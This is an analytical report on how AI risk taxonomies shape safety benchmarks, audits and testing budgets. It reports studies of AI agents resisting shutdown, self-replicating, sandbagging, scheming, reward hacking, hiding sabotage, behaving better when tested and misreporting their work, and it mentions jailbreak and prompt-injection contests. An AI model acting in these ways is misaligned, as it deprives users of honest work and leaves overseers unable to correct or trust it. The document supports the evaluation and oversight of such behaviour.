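| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of a test |
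|---|---|---|
| Testers look for it and understand it | 170 | Trying a fixed set of known jailbreaks |
| Testers look for it but don't fully understand it | 33 | Searching automatically for new jailbreaks |
| Others understand it, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | Checking how a self-driving system copes with unfamiliar conditions |
| Nobody has foreseen it | 2 | Letting several agents interact and looking for surprises |

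AILuminate and AIR-Bench are in the first group. One of the two benchmarks in the last group used test questions written by a language model. These questions revealed behaviour that nobody had set out to find, including sycophancy and signs that models pursued their own goals. The other benchmark showed herd behaviour among agents.

A test for sabotage would belong in the first group once people knew what sabotage looked like and had a settled way to provoke it, so the figure of 170 doesn't measure how many benchmarks ignore alignment failures. The figure of two is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write prompts for a failure that nobody has imagined. A fixed benchmark is unlikely to reveal failures that nobody expected, and 89 per cent of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data.

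Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34 per cent, explicitly list the risks they don't cover, so readers of the rest have to work out the gaps themselves. Adding a sentence such as "we did not test agents" would fix this with little effort.

The format of the tests also excludes some failures. In 68 per cent of the benchmarks, the model gets one question and gives one answer, which makes sabotage and power-seeking hard to test for, as in AILuminate.

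Scoring also hides differences in how serious failures are. For 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Under this scoring, a bank's assistant that skipped one transaction would get the same mark as one that skipped 150. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

The researchers describe their counts as indicative. Their search terms included "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" but not "deception", "sabotage" or "agent", although papers on those subjects could still match "safety" or "alignment". The search also required the word "benchmark", so it could miss tests that developers describe only as evaluations.

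### From a refusal rate to a risk

A refusal rate doesn't show how often people will encounter a harmful reply, because some requests are much more common than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The first part of the formula is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The second is the share of real queries that make such requests. The researchers apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

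The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are swapped in the last two rows of the paper's main table, as its appendix shows, and so are the results. The table below uses the appendix's refusal rates and converts everything to queries per million.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Published result per million | Recalculated result per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
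| Self-harm | 0.978 | 500 | About 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1,400 | About 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 7,900 | About 11,500 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 59,300 | About 1,200 | 11,504 |

For violence, the calculation is (1 − 0.848) × 7,900, or about 1,201. The published figure of 11,500 can't be right, because it is higher than the total number of violent requests. If the refusal rates in the main table were correct, the formula would give about 1,533 for violence and 9,014 for sexual content. With either set of refusal rates, the figure for sexual content is much higher than the figure for violence, which reverses the order in the published table.

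The corrected figures support the researchers' argument. The model refused violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but a user would be almost ten times as likely to get an answer about sexual content as one about violent content.

The formula still assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as AIR-Bench's prompts and that WildChat's users are typical, and both assumptions are doubtful. AIR-Bench also doesn't count ambiguous replies as refusals, so some of the 11,504 replies might be harmless.

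Frequency also leaves out severity. Eleven bad replies about self-harm could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. To show how severity might be included, the researchers estimate what copyright violations could cost a small chatbot service each year. They multiply five figures:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests disguised with jailbreaks, 0.6 per cent
- the share of queries that look like jailbreaks, about 1 per cent
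- the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, about 0.2 per cent
- the number of queries a year, about 3.65 million
- a typical award of damages, $31,591.

The product is roughly $14,000, which the researchers round to $10,000 because they want only the order of magnitude. The second figure is especially unreliable because most jailbreaks don't involve copyright. The estimate also uses a typical award, although rare awards of millions of dollars would raise the average.

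Another example is teenagers asking chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assumed far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This is a rough estimate of exposure and doesn't count people harmed, but it shows how two systems with the same failure rate can pose very different risks.

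Alignment failures need a different version of the formula because nobody asks for them, so there is nothing to refuse. A bank could multiply the number of long jobs its assistant does by the share it misreports. If the assistant did 10,000 long jobs a year and misreported 2 per cent of them, the bank would receive 200 false reports a year. WildChat can't supply either number, since it records what users ask for, and the request that leads to a false report may be ordinary.

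### Six tests of agents' own tendencies

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. All 40 test whether agents behave safely when they can use tools, run code or otherwise affect their surroundings. The paper classifies each benchmark by what puts the agent under pressure to misbehave.

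| Source of pressure | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent reads | 13 | A web page contains hidden instructions |
| Other agents | 9 | Agents secretly agree on prices |
| The task or its incentives | 8 | Breaking a rule makes a target easier to meet |
| The agent's own tendencies | 6 | The agent resists being shut down |
| The user | 4 | Someone asks the agent to commit fraud |

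The six benchmarks in the fourth row are the ones most relevant to alignment failures:

- **RepliBench** has 86 tasks that test whether agents can copy themselves to other computers and keep running.
- **AgentMisalignment** tests for avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown, sandbagging and power-seeking.
- **SHADE-Arena** gives agents a hidden harmful objective to complete while they appear to do ordinary work under supervision.
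- **PropensityBench** has 5,874 scenarios that test whether agents would use dangerous capabilities if they had them.
- **Scheming Propensity** tests for self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting a goal from change.
- **Shutdown Resistance** ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. One of them, Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 97 per cent of its trials.

Tests exist for some of the categories that had none in the EU count. RepliBench covers self-replication, and AgentMisalignment and SHADE-Arena cover evading oversight. Several of the nine multi-agent benchmarks cover collusion. But all six tests of agents' own tendencies date from 2025 or 2026, and none appears to be among the 210 benchmarks in the previous review.

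Even these six don't all measure what an agent tends to do. RepliBench measures whether an agent can replicate itself, and SHADE-Arena's testers give the agents their harmful objective. Li and colleagues classify only three of the 40 benchmarks as measuring dispositions, meaning underlying tendencies or capabilities that might not show in a single action. The other 37 assess a particular action, the outcome of a task or a pattern across several scenarios.

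Dispositions are hard to measure because small changes in a test can produce very different results. In Scheming Propensity, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59 per cent to 3 per cent, and more oversight sometimes increased it. A tester who tried only one version could have concluded that the agent schemed often or that it rarely did, depending on the version.

However, more than six benchmarks bear on alignment failures. The eight that rely on the task or its incentives don't need an attacker either. One of them, ODCV-Bench, pressures agents to meet performance targets and records whether they break ethical or legal rules to do so, which is close to reward hacking. Others in the group test robots for household hazards, so adding all eight to the six would overstate the coverage.

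The coding involved judgement too. One researcher assigned the risk categories, and AI models then suggested corrections. The models left 99.1 per cent of entries unchanged, but the researchers warn that seeing the existing answers probably influenced the models. The review covers only published benchmarks, so it can't show what companies test privately.

### What agent benchmarks still miss

None of the 40 benchmarks clearly covers the bank's false report. Li and colleagues use ten risk categories, and the closest is "robustness and reliability", which includes agents that act on invented information and errors that spread through a long task. Seven benchmarks address this category, but none as a main subject. Tests of ordinary work such as OWE-Bench, which records false claims of success, may cover this kind of failure better.

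Any agent doing a long job could lose some of its instructions, and the review also found no benchmark that tests for this. An agent's working memory holds a limited amount of text, and when it fills up, software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary. The summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent may then do something it was told not to do, even if no one has attacked it and it has no hidden goal. Li and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent took destructive actions after losing instructions this way.

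A tester could check this fairly easily by giving an agent a rule at the start of a job long enough to trigger a summary, then seeing whether the agent still follows the rule afterward. If it doesn't, the summary would help explain why. If the rule is missing from the summary, the software needs fixing, and there is less reason to suspect that the model ignored the rule.

The test environments are also limited. Only five of the 40 benchmarks use live systems or realistic tools in isolated containers, and 26 restrict agents to a fixed set of tools. An agent may look safe because it has little opportunity to do damage. Twenty-four benchmarks measure safety but not whether the agent does its job, which favours agents that refuse tasks.

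### When benchmarks rank models differently

If agent benchmarks all measured one general quality called safety, they should rank models similarly. Li and colleagues checked this by testing 12 models on four benchmarks and comparing the rankings with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

To calculate W, the researcher ranks the models from 1 to 12 on each benchmark and adds up each model's four ranks. If the benchmarks agreed perfectly, the best model would have a total of 4 and the worst would have 48. If they disagreed so much that the differences cancelled out, every model would have the average total, 26. W measures how far the totals spread out from that average:

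W = S / 2,288

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and 26. Its largest possible value with 12 models, four rankings and no ties is 2,288. W is therefore 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when all the models have the same total.

The result was W = 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. If the rankings had been random, there would have been a 94 per cent chance of at least this much agreement. Four random rankings produce an average W of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than random rankings do on average. A model's place on one benchmark did not help predict its place on the others.

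This result comes from only four benchmarks, and a high p-value doesn't prove that there is no agreement. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks by chance. W combines all four rankings, so it doesn't show whether any two of them agreed.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench tests pressure from performance targets. None of the four is in the group that tests agents' own tendencies, so the result doesn't show whether tests of scheming and shutdown resistance would agree with each other.

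Buyers have reason to be cautious about reports of "agent safety". The term may cover both refusing to help a fraudster and ignoring a malicious web page, which seem to be different skills. It would be risky to assume that either one predicts whether an agent will sabotage its work, since sabotage has even less in common with them.

### Where the reviews agree

The three reviews cover different benchmarks, so their percentages can't be combined into one figure for the whole field. But they all support the conclusion that most published tests examine how a model handles questions or pressure chosen by someone else, and comparatively few examine what it does on its own initiative. A company that wants evidence about deception or sabotage has to look for a specialised test or build one.

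It is less clear that risk taxonomies caused this pattern. MMLU takes its questions from exams, so its omission of self-replication did not come from a safety list. Only 38 per cent of the 210 safety benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Published lists may have influenced some of the others indirectly, but in many cases convenience is a simpler explanation, because a single question with a fixed answer is easy to ask and mark.

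Vanschoren (2025) reached a similar view by surveying benchmarks for the risks in a draft of the EU's Code. Vanschoren wrote the report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, as an outside expert for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The report describes safety benchmarks as still developing and warns that fixed tests may miss unforeseen harms, so human red teams and monitoring after release are also necessary.

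The report shows how much the EU count's results for individual risks depended on its six sources. The count linked 88.2 per cent of questions to harmful manipulation, mostly because it included hallucination and bias, and only 0.8 per cent to cyber offence. Vanschoren describes manipulation testing as at an early stage and cybersecurity testing as quite mature, so the number of questions about a subject is evidently a poor measure of how well anyone can test it.

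Vanschoren also warns that test questions written by AI models can be unreliable, which complicates the example of the benchmark that used such questions to uncover unforeseen behaviour. The method may be good for finding behaviour to investigate, but a tester would still need to confirm that behaviour in a more careful test before quantifying it. A separate review, summarised by the European Commission, gives nine reasons to be cautious about AI benchmarks in general, one of which is that many don't measure what they are supposed to.

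These gaps could eventually affect which models face the EU's strictest rules. Vanschoren proposes that regulators consider safety benchmarks alongside capability when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, because a less capable model can still have dangerous tendencies. To limit costs, the most demanding tests would apply only to models above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk fields. This is a sensible way to ration expensive tests, but it could miss a less capable model that habitually deceives its operators unless one of the cheaper tests could detect deception.

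## How do the lists shape audits and compliance reports?

An audit needs a stated set of requirements, and risk taxonomies often supply them. The taxonomy then affects the audit's scope, the evidence the auditor requests and the findings the auditor can record.

Suppose the bank hires an auditor to review its fraud-checking assistant against NIST's Generative AI Profile. They agree that three of the 12 risks matter: confabulation, data privacy and information security. For confabulation, the auditor asks for the supplier's accuracy test results and the name of the manager who approved them. Nobody requests the log of opened transactions, because the accuracy tests don't use it. An auditor who found the log anyway might notice the 150 unopened transactions and record them under confabulation, the closest category. The bank would then probably ask its supplier for a more accurate model, which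 might still skip transactions.

An audit under a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is similarly limited, because the auditor mostly works from the organisation's own list of risks.

Audits also differ in what they check. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between checking that a company followed its procedures, that its safeguards work, and that it identified the right risks. Only the last check would evaluate the list itself, and companies tend not to promise it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of compliance with its own framework. Either company could pass such an audit without testing for a risk that its framework left out.

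### One finding in several frameworks

Many organisations have to report against more than one framework, and a crosswalk between frameworks saves them from writing up each finding several times. HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside hackers, builds crosswalks into its reports. Gautam explains in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that the company classifies findings by OWASP's lists for language models and for agents. Software then matches each accepted finding to governance frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATLAS. Compliance staff can read the result without needing a spreadsheet or a security engineer's help.

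The table below shows how a crosswalk might treat two findings about the bank's assistant. It uses the categories as earlier sections described them, and HackerOne's own matches may differ.

| List | A fraudster's hidden instruction makes the assistant skip payments | The assistant skips payments unprompted and reports checking them |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
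| OWASP, agents | Agent goal hijack | Rogue agents, arguably |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection | None |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Information security | Confabulation |

The entries for the fraudster's attack all describe an outsider getting an instruction into the system. The unprompted failure is a factual error in one list and an insider threat in another, and it has no entry in a third. A compliance officer who read only the NIST entry would probably send the finding to whoever deals with hallucinations.

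Gautam describes a similar loss with older lists. If an attacker's injected instructions pass through several tools and cause more damage at each one, filing the attack under a category for ordinary websites "loses critical context about how the system actually failed". HackerOne responds by using newer categories, including one for failures of agent autonomy. That should help, but a crosswalk can only translate findings that testers have already made. HackerOne's reports cover exploits that testers have confirmed, so an assistant that misreports its work without being attacked may never appear in them.

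Gautam acknowledges that the reports don't certify compliance. They also need to be kept up to date. Gautam gives the August 2026 start of the AI Act's high-risk rules as one reason to act quickly, but the EU has postponed that deadline.

### Marks for explaining what is missing

An auditor can also examine the list. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent and gave equal weight to four groups of criteria: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

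Two parts of the first group concern risks that a framework leaves out. One is whether the company justifies its exclusions. The other is whether it commits to open-ended red teaming. Their shares of the total score are:

- Justifying exclusions: 25% × 40% × 50% = 5%
- Open-ended red teaming: 25% × 20% = 5%

| Company | Overall score | Justifying exclusions | Open-ended red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
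| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

A company could score well on exclusions by covering all the main risks in the research literature and dividing loss of control into parts, such as deception and self-replication. Otherwise it had to justify each omission with research, its own threat modelling or the judgement of named experts. Cohere openly rejected autonomy and self-replication as categories because it considered studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. This earned only 10 per cent, but an auditor can check in a year whether the studies have improved, which isn't possible when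 a company gives no reason.

Companies score even lower on open-ended red teaming. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. OpenAI used to have one, a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, which it set up in an early version of its framework. In that version, OpenAI also admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

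In principle, a company could score zero on both parts and still get 90 per cent overall. But the median score is 18 per cent, so ten extra points would be a big improvement, and the weights give companies some reason to look beyond their lists.

The grading covers only what companies commit to in their frameworks, so a company that scored zero for open-ended red teaming may still do it. Anthropic described such work in a 2022 research paper. Anthropic's marks are for its May 2025 policy, which had no separate threshold for misaligned systems.

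### A list that named self-replication

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their most powerful new models, giving "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
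- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on whether red teaming covered all five areas.

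The reasons for the other marks show how naming a risk affects an assessment. Amazon and Meta failed because the researchers found no evidence of red teaming for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. Microsoft failed because its testing framework didn't include autonomy and self-replication. Google failed over tool use. Self-replication probably seemed a remote danger to many people in 2023, but because it was on the list, the researchers could record that a company hadn't shown any work on it. Deception and sabotage weren't on the list, so no company could lose a mark for ignoring them.

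However, yes-or-no scoring hides how far a company fell short. Google, which fell short in one area, got the same zero as Palantir, for which the researchers found no evidence of any red teaming. The passes also need checking, since the reason given for Anthropic's mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication. Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that Anthropic published test results on autonomous replication, so the mark may well be right, but an auditor would want that evidence next to it.

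Compliance scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images because their main models didn't produce any.

### What happened when researchers turned the AI Act into benchmarks

In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the AI Act. INSAIT (2024) quotes a European Commission spokesperson welcoming it as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, but COMPL-AI isn't an official compliance test.

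The researchers started from six ethical principles in the Act, derived technical requirements from each, and looked for benchmarks that could measure them. They found 27 and ran them on 12 language models. The tests for "robustness", for example, include rewording exam questions or adding spelling mistakes to see whether a model's answers change.

The method produced no tests for one of the six principles, that people should be able to control and oversee AI systems appropriately. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) treats this principle as concerning how people deploy a system and placing no technical requirements on the model inside it.

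Guldimann and colleagues also left corrigibility unmeasured. In AI safety, corrigibility usually means that a system accepts correction, for instance by letting people change its goals or shut it down. They explain that it had no clear technical definition or benchmark, and that it depends heavily on parts of the system other than the model.

Article 7 of the Act, which the researchers cite, is about how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, not how easily they can correct the model. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan even if every attempt to retrain its model fails, but it can't easily recover money from a fraudulent payment even if the model is easy to correct. A benchmark for one kind of corrigibility could therefore mislead people who care about the other.

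Where COMPL-AI had no direct test for a requirement, it sometimes used a substitute. The EU AI Act requires that people can interpret the output of high-risk systems. COMPL-AI instead checks whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right, which is useful but much narrower. Its closest test of deception has 74 scenarios in which someone asks whether the model is human and the model must say it is not. A model could pass all 74 and still deceive users in other ways, such as by claiming to have checked 200 transactions when it had not.

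The researchers say plainly what they couldn't measure and ask for more research on it. A company that copied only the scores into a compliance report would leave out that warning.

### Audits with sabotage in scope

Some outside assessments in 2026 covered alignment failures, mostly because a company or an evaluator had decided in advance that they should. Anthropic, for example, had promised a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and asked METR to review it. METR (2025) had already reviewed a pilot report on two earlier models.

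Anthropic's report defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. It lists eight routes to this outcome, including planting hidden flaws in code, tampering with the training data of future models, and distorting decisions inside governments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the evidence and reasoning for each route. It also rates the claim that low risk on all eight means low sabotage risk overall, and agrees that the list is complete enough to support that claim.

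METR saw the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers changed some of METR's ratings. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

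The report also made four general claims, which METR rated as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
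| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

METR asked whether Anthropic's assessment would have found a problem if there were one, whereas an auditor who checked only procedures could have stopped after confirming that Anthropic carried it out and found nothing. METR's two main doubts were that the model might have recognised the tests and behaved better in them, and that the main evidence against dangerous autonomous skills was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

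METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The bank's false report is far too minor to count as sabotage under Anthropic's definition, but similar behaviour influenced METR's review. METR observed that Opus 4.6 often seemed to rationalise incomplete work, for instance by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be more. Small failures outside an audit's scope can therefore still be useful evidence about a test.

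METR also reviewed the section on automated AI research in another Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. A reviewer who checked only for full automation would have had no reason to raise this objection.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered misalignment risks from agents working inside those companies. In a review of a company's own report, by contrast, the company decides which argument to make and the reviewer looks for weaknesses in it.

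These reviews depend on goodwill. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic was authorised to request an external review but hadn't done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's (2026) commentary on the report the company published in August.

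### What fixed lists are good for

One good reason for auditors to want a fixed list is that it lets them compare companies, or the same company over time. Stelling and colleagues kept their criteria fixed while xAI revised its framework in 2025. The February version promised to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside red teams some information, and xAI's marks on the relevant criteria fell. Someone who read only the August version might not have noticed that anything was missing.

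Fixed lists also make it easier to check whether companies keep their commitments. The two people who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 marks, partly because the wording was vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

Companies also benefit from precision. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to run six named tests can tell whether it has followed its framework.

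A company that faces fines for breaking specific promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Stelling and colleagues report the view that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and accept that flexibility may suit frameworks that companies use mainly to learn. Lists also go out of date quickly. The White House's 2023 list included self-replication but not agents tampering with their own records, which some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An auditor who needs a score for everything may also have to leave out what nobody can yet measure, as COMPL-AI found with corrigibility.

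Most of these objections are to treating a list as complete, but an audit can use a fixed list without assuming it covers everything. The bank could require its auditor to test the agreed risks, explain any it leaves out, and record anything else that went wrong while the assistant did its normal work. This would cost more, and nobody could compare the unexpected findings across suppliers. A supplier could also fairly object to a penalty for a failure that its contract never defined, so the bank might have to limit penalties to failures on the list and use other findings only to justify further testing.

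## How do risk categories steer testing budgets?

Every test costs money, so a team that tests more for one failure usually has to test less for another. Suppose the supplier of the bank's fraud-checking assistant can afford 1,000 tests and divides them equally among AILuminate's 12 hazards. Each hazard gets about 83 tests, and none are left for the false report about 200 transactions, because it isn't one of the 12.

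### What 83 tests can find

Even a failure on the list may escape 83 tests. If it occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 83 runs catch it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 57% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 8% | About 3,000 |

Testing all 12 hazards 299 times each would take nearly 3,600 runs, more than three times the supplier's budget. Even if 83 runs find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For an assistant that does 10,000 long jobs a year, that would mean up to 350 failures.

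The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that testers recognise every failure they see. They may miss deception, because a false report can look exactly like a true one. If testers noticed only half the cases, 83 runs would have a 34 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs.

If the supplier adds "misreporting its own work" as a thirteenth category, each category gets about 77 tests. The chance of catching a 1 per cent failure falls from 57 to 54 per cent in each of the original 12 categories and rises from zero to 54 per cent in the new one. This looks like a good trade only if every test costs the same. A chat prompt takes seconds, while a test of misreporting needs transaction files, a long job and someone to compare the report with the log. If such a test cost 50 times as much as a prompt, an equal share of the budget would pay for only one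 run in the new category. Buying 299 runs would cost about 15 times the whole budget.

An equal division of money can therefore leave alignment failures almost untested, even when they are on the list.

### The EU's €9 million tender

Public contracts are among the few places where outsiders can see how testing money is divided by risk. In 2025 the EU's AI Office looked for contractors to help it evaluate general-purpose models. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes six lots, five of which cover particular systemic risks. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives an amount for each. SamuelK works in procurement support and wanted AI safety researchers to bid.

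| Lot | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

These add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the July call for bids, gives an estimate of €9.33 million, so the final amount for at least one lot may differ.

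Loss of control received as much money as weapons of mass destruction, so it was not neglected. The money pays for workshops that model how the risk could arise, new tests that only the Commission can see, red teaming on request, and regular briefings. The lot for agent-testing software should also help address this risk.

The first four lots cover the same four risks that the Code of Practice specifies, but the tender was public before the Commission had finished the Code. The AI Office probably settled on its priorities once and wrote them into both documents, rather than basing the tender on the Code. The fifth lot matches none of the Code's four specified risks, so the AI Office was also willing to pay for work outside them.

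By February 2026, some winners had announced their contracts. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with two partners and three subcontractors. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes the sociotechnical project, which runs to the end of 2028. Neither announcement gives the contract's value. If the budget for the first lot stayed at the planned €1.8 million, FAR.AI and its five collaborators would share about €600,000 a year.

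Such contracts may also influence who wins later ones. SamuelK advises that a bidder needs at least one significant reference project. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's consortium, notes that this is its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US. When a risk has its own budget line, specialists in it build a record of paid work that helps them win the next contract, but they can't build that record on failures no government has asked about.

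Staffing may have a similar effect. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They may find it easier to judge a hacking test than a test of whether a model misleads its developer, though security training also helps with investigating agents that break out of their environment.

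### British contracts for capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has also hired outside contractors. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the Institute's parent department, records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, initially estimated at £2.5 million. The notice doesn't divide the sum between cyber and autonomy, so it doesn't show which was the higher priority. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* lists a second contract, valued at £2.3 million, for running a fund that pays outsiders to write evaluations.

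Both contracts refer to capabilities, so a contractor could fulfil them without testing propensities. The Institute may well pay for propensity tests in other ways, including through its own staff. Still, a supplier bidding for this work would have good reason to hire people who can measure capabilities.

### Counting tests when nobody publishes the costs

Companies are much harder to examine because the major AI developers don't publish what they spend on testing for each risk. They also run many tests they never publish, so the number of published tests, or of models tested, is only a rough substitute for spending figures.

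Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security company's own safety tests, had 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. Gray Swan sorts them into nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five are general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). The tracker's front page doesn't divide the 17 by area, but it features three benchmarks with their areas:

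| Benchmark | Risk area | What it measures | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Misuse Safeguards | Chemical | How often a jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons | 54 |
| Biological Misuse Safeguards | Biological | How often a jailbreak gets help with biological weapons | 54 |
| Reward Hacking | Loss of control | How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios | 20 |

The three areas have the same number of benchmarks, but Gray Swan has tested far fewer models for reward hacking than for either kind of weapon. Agents are slower to test, and some older models may not work well as agents, so the difference doesn't prove that Gray Swan considers reward hacking less important.

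Strikingly, Gray Swan includes reward hacking at all, and files it under a catastrophic risk. This benchmark would suit the bank's assistant better than almost any other described so far, because the tasks are ordinary and nobody attacks the agent. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, so a tester who gave it 83 similar tasks would have only about a 49 per cent chance of catching it even once.

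Gray Swan's prize money is a clearer case of spending that follows a threat model. The company has paid more than $1 million to participants in public competitions to find jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the latest one, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. No other kind of testing described here comes close to that volume. The competitions work because participants can try an attack in a minute and immediately see whether it succeeded. A similar contest for sabotage that a model commits on its own would be difficult to run, because entrants would have to wait for the model to act without prompting it.

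Another tracker, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, covers models from 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it has four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Like the EU's tender, it treats loss of control as a separate category alongside the established dangers.

### Two changes to company lists

If risk categories steer testing, removing one should reduce the tests for that risk, and adding one should increase them. In 2025, one company removed a category covering a model's ability to influence people, and another company added one.

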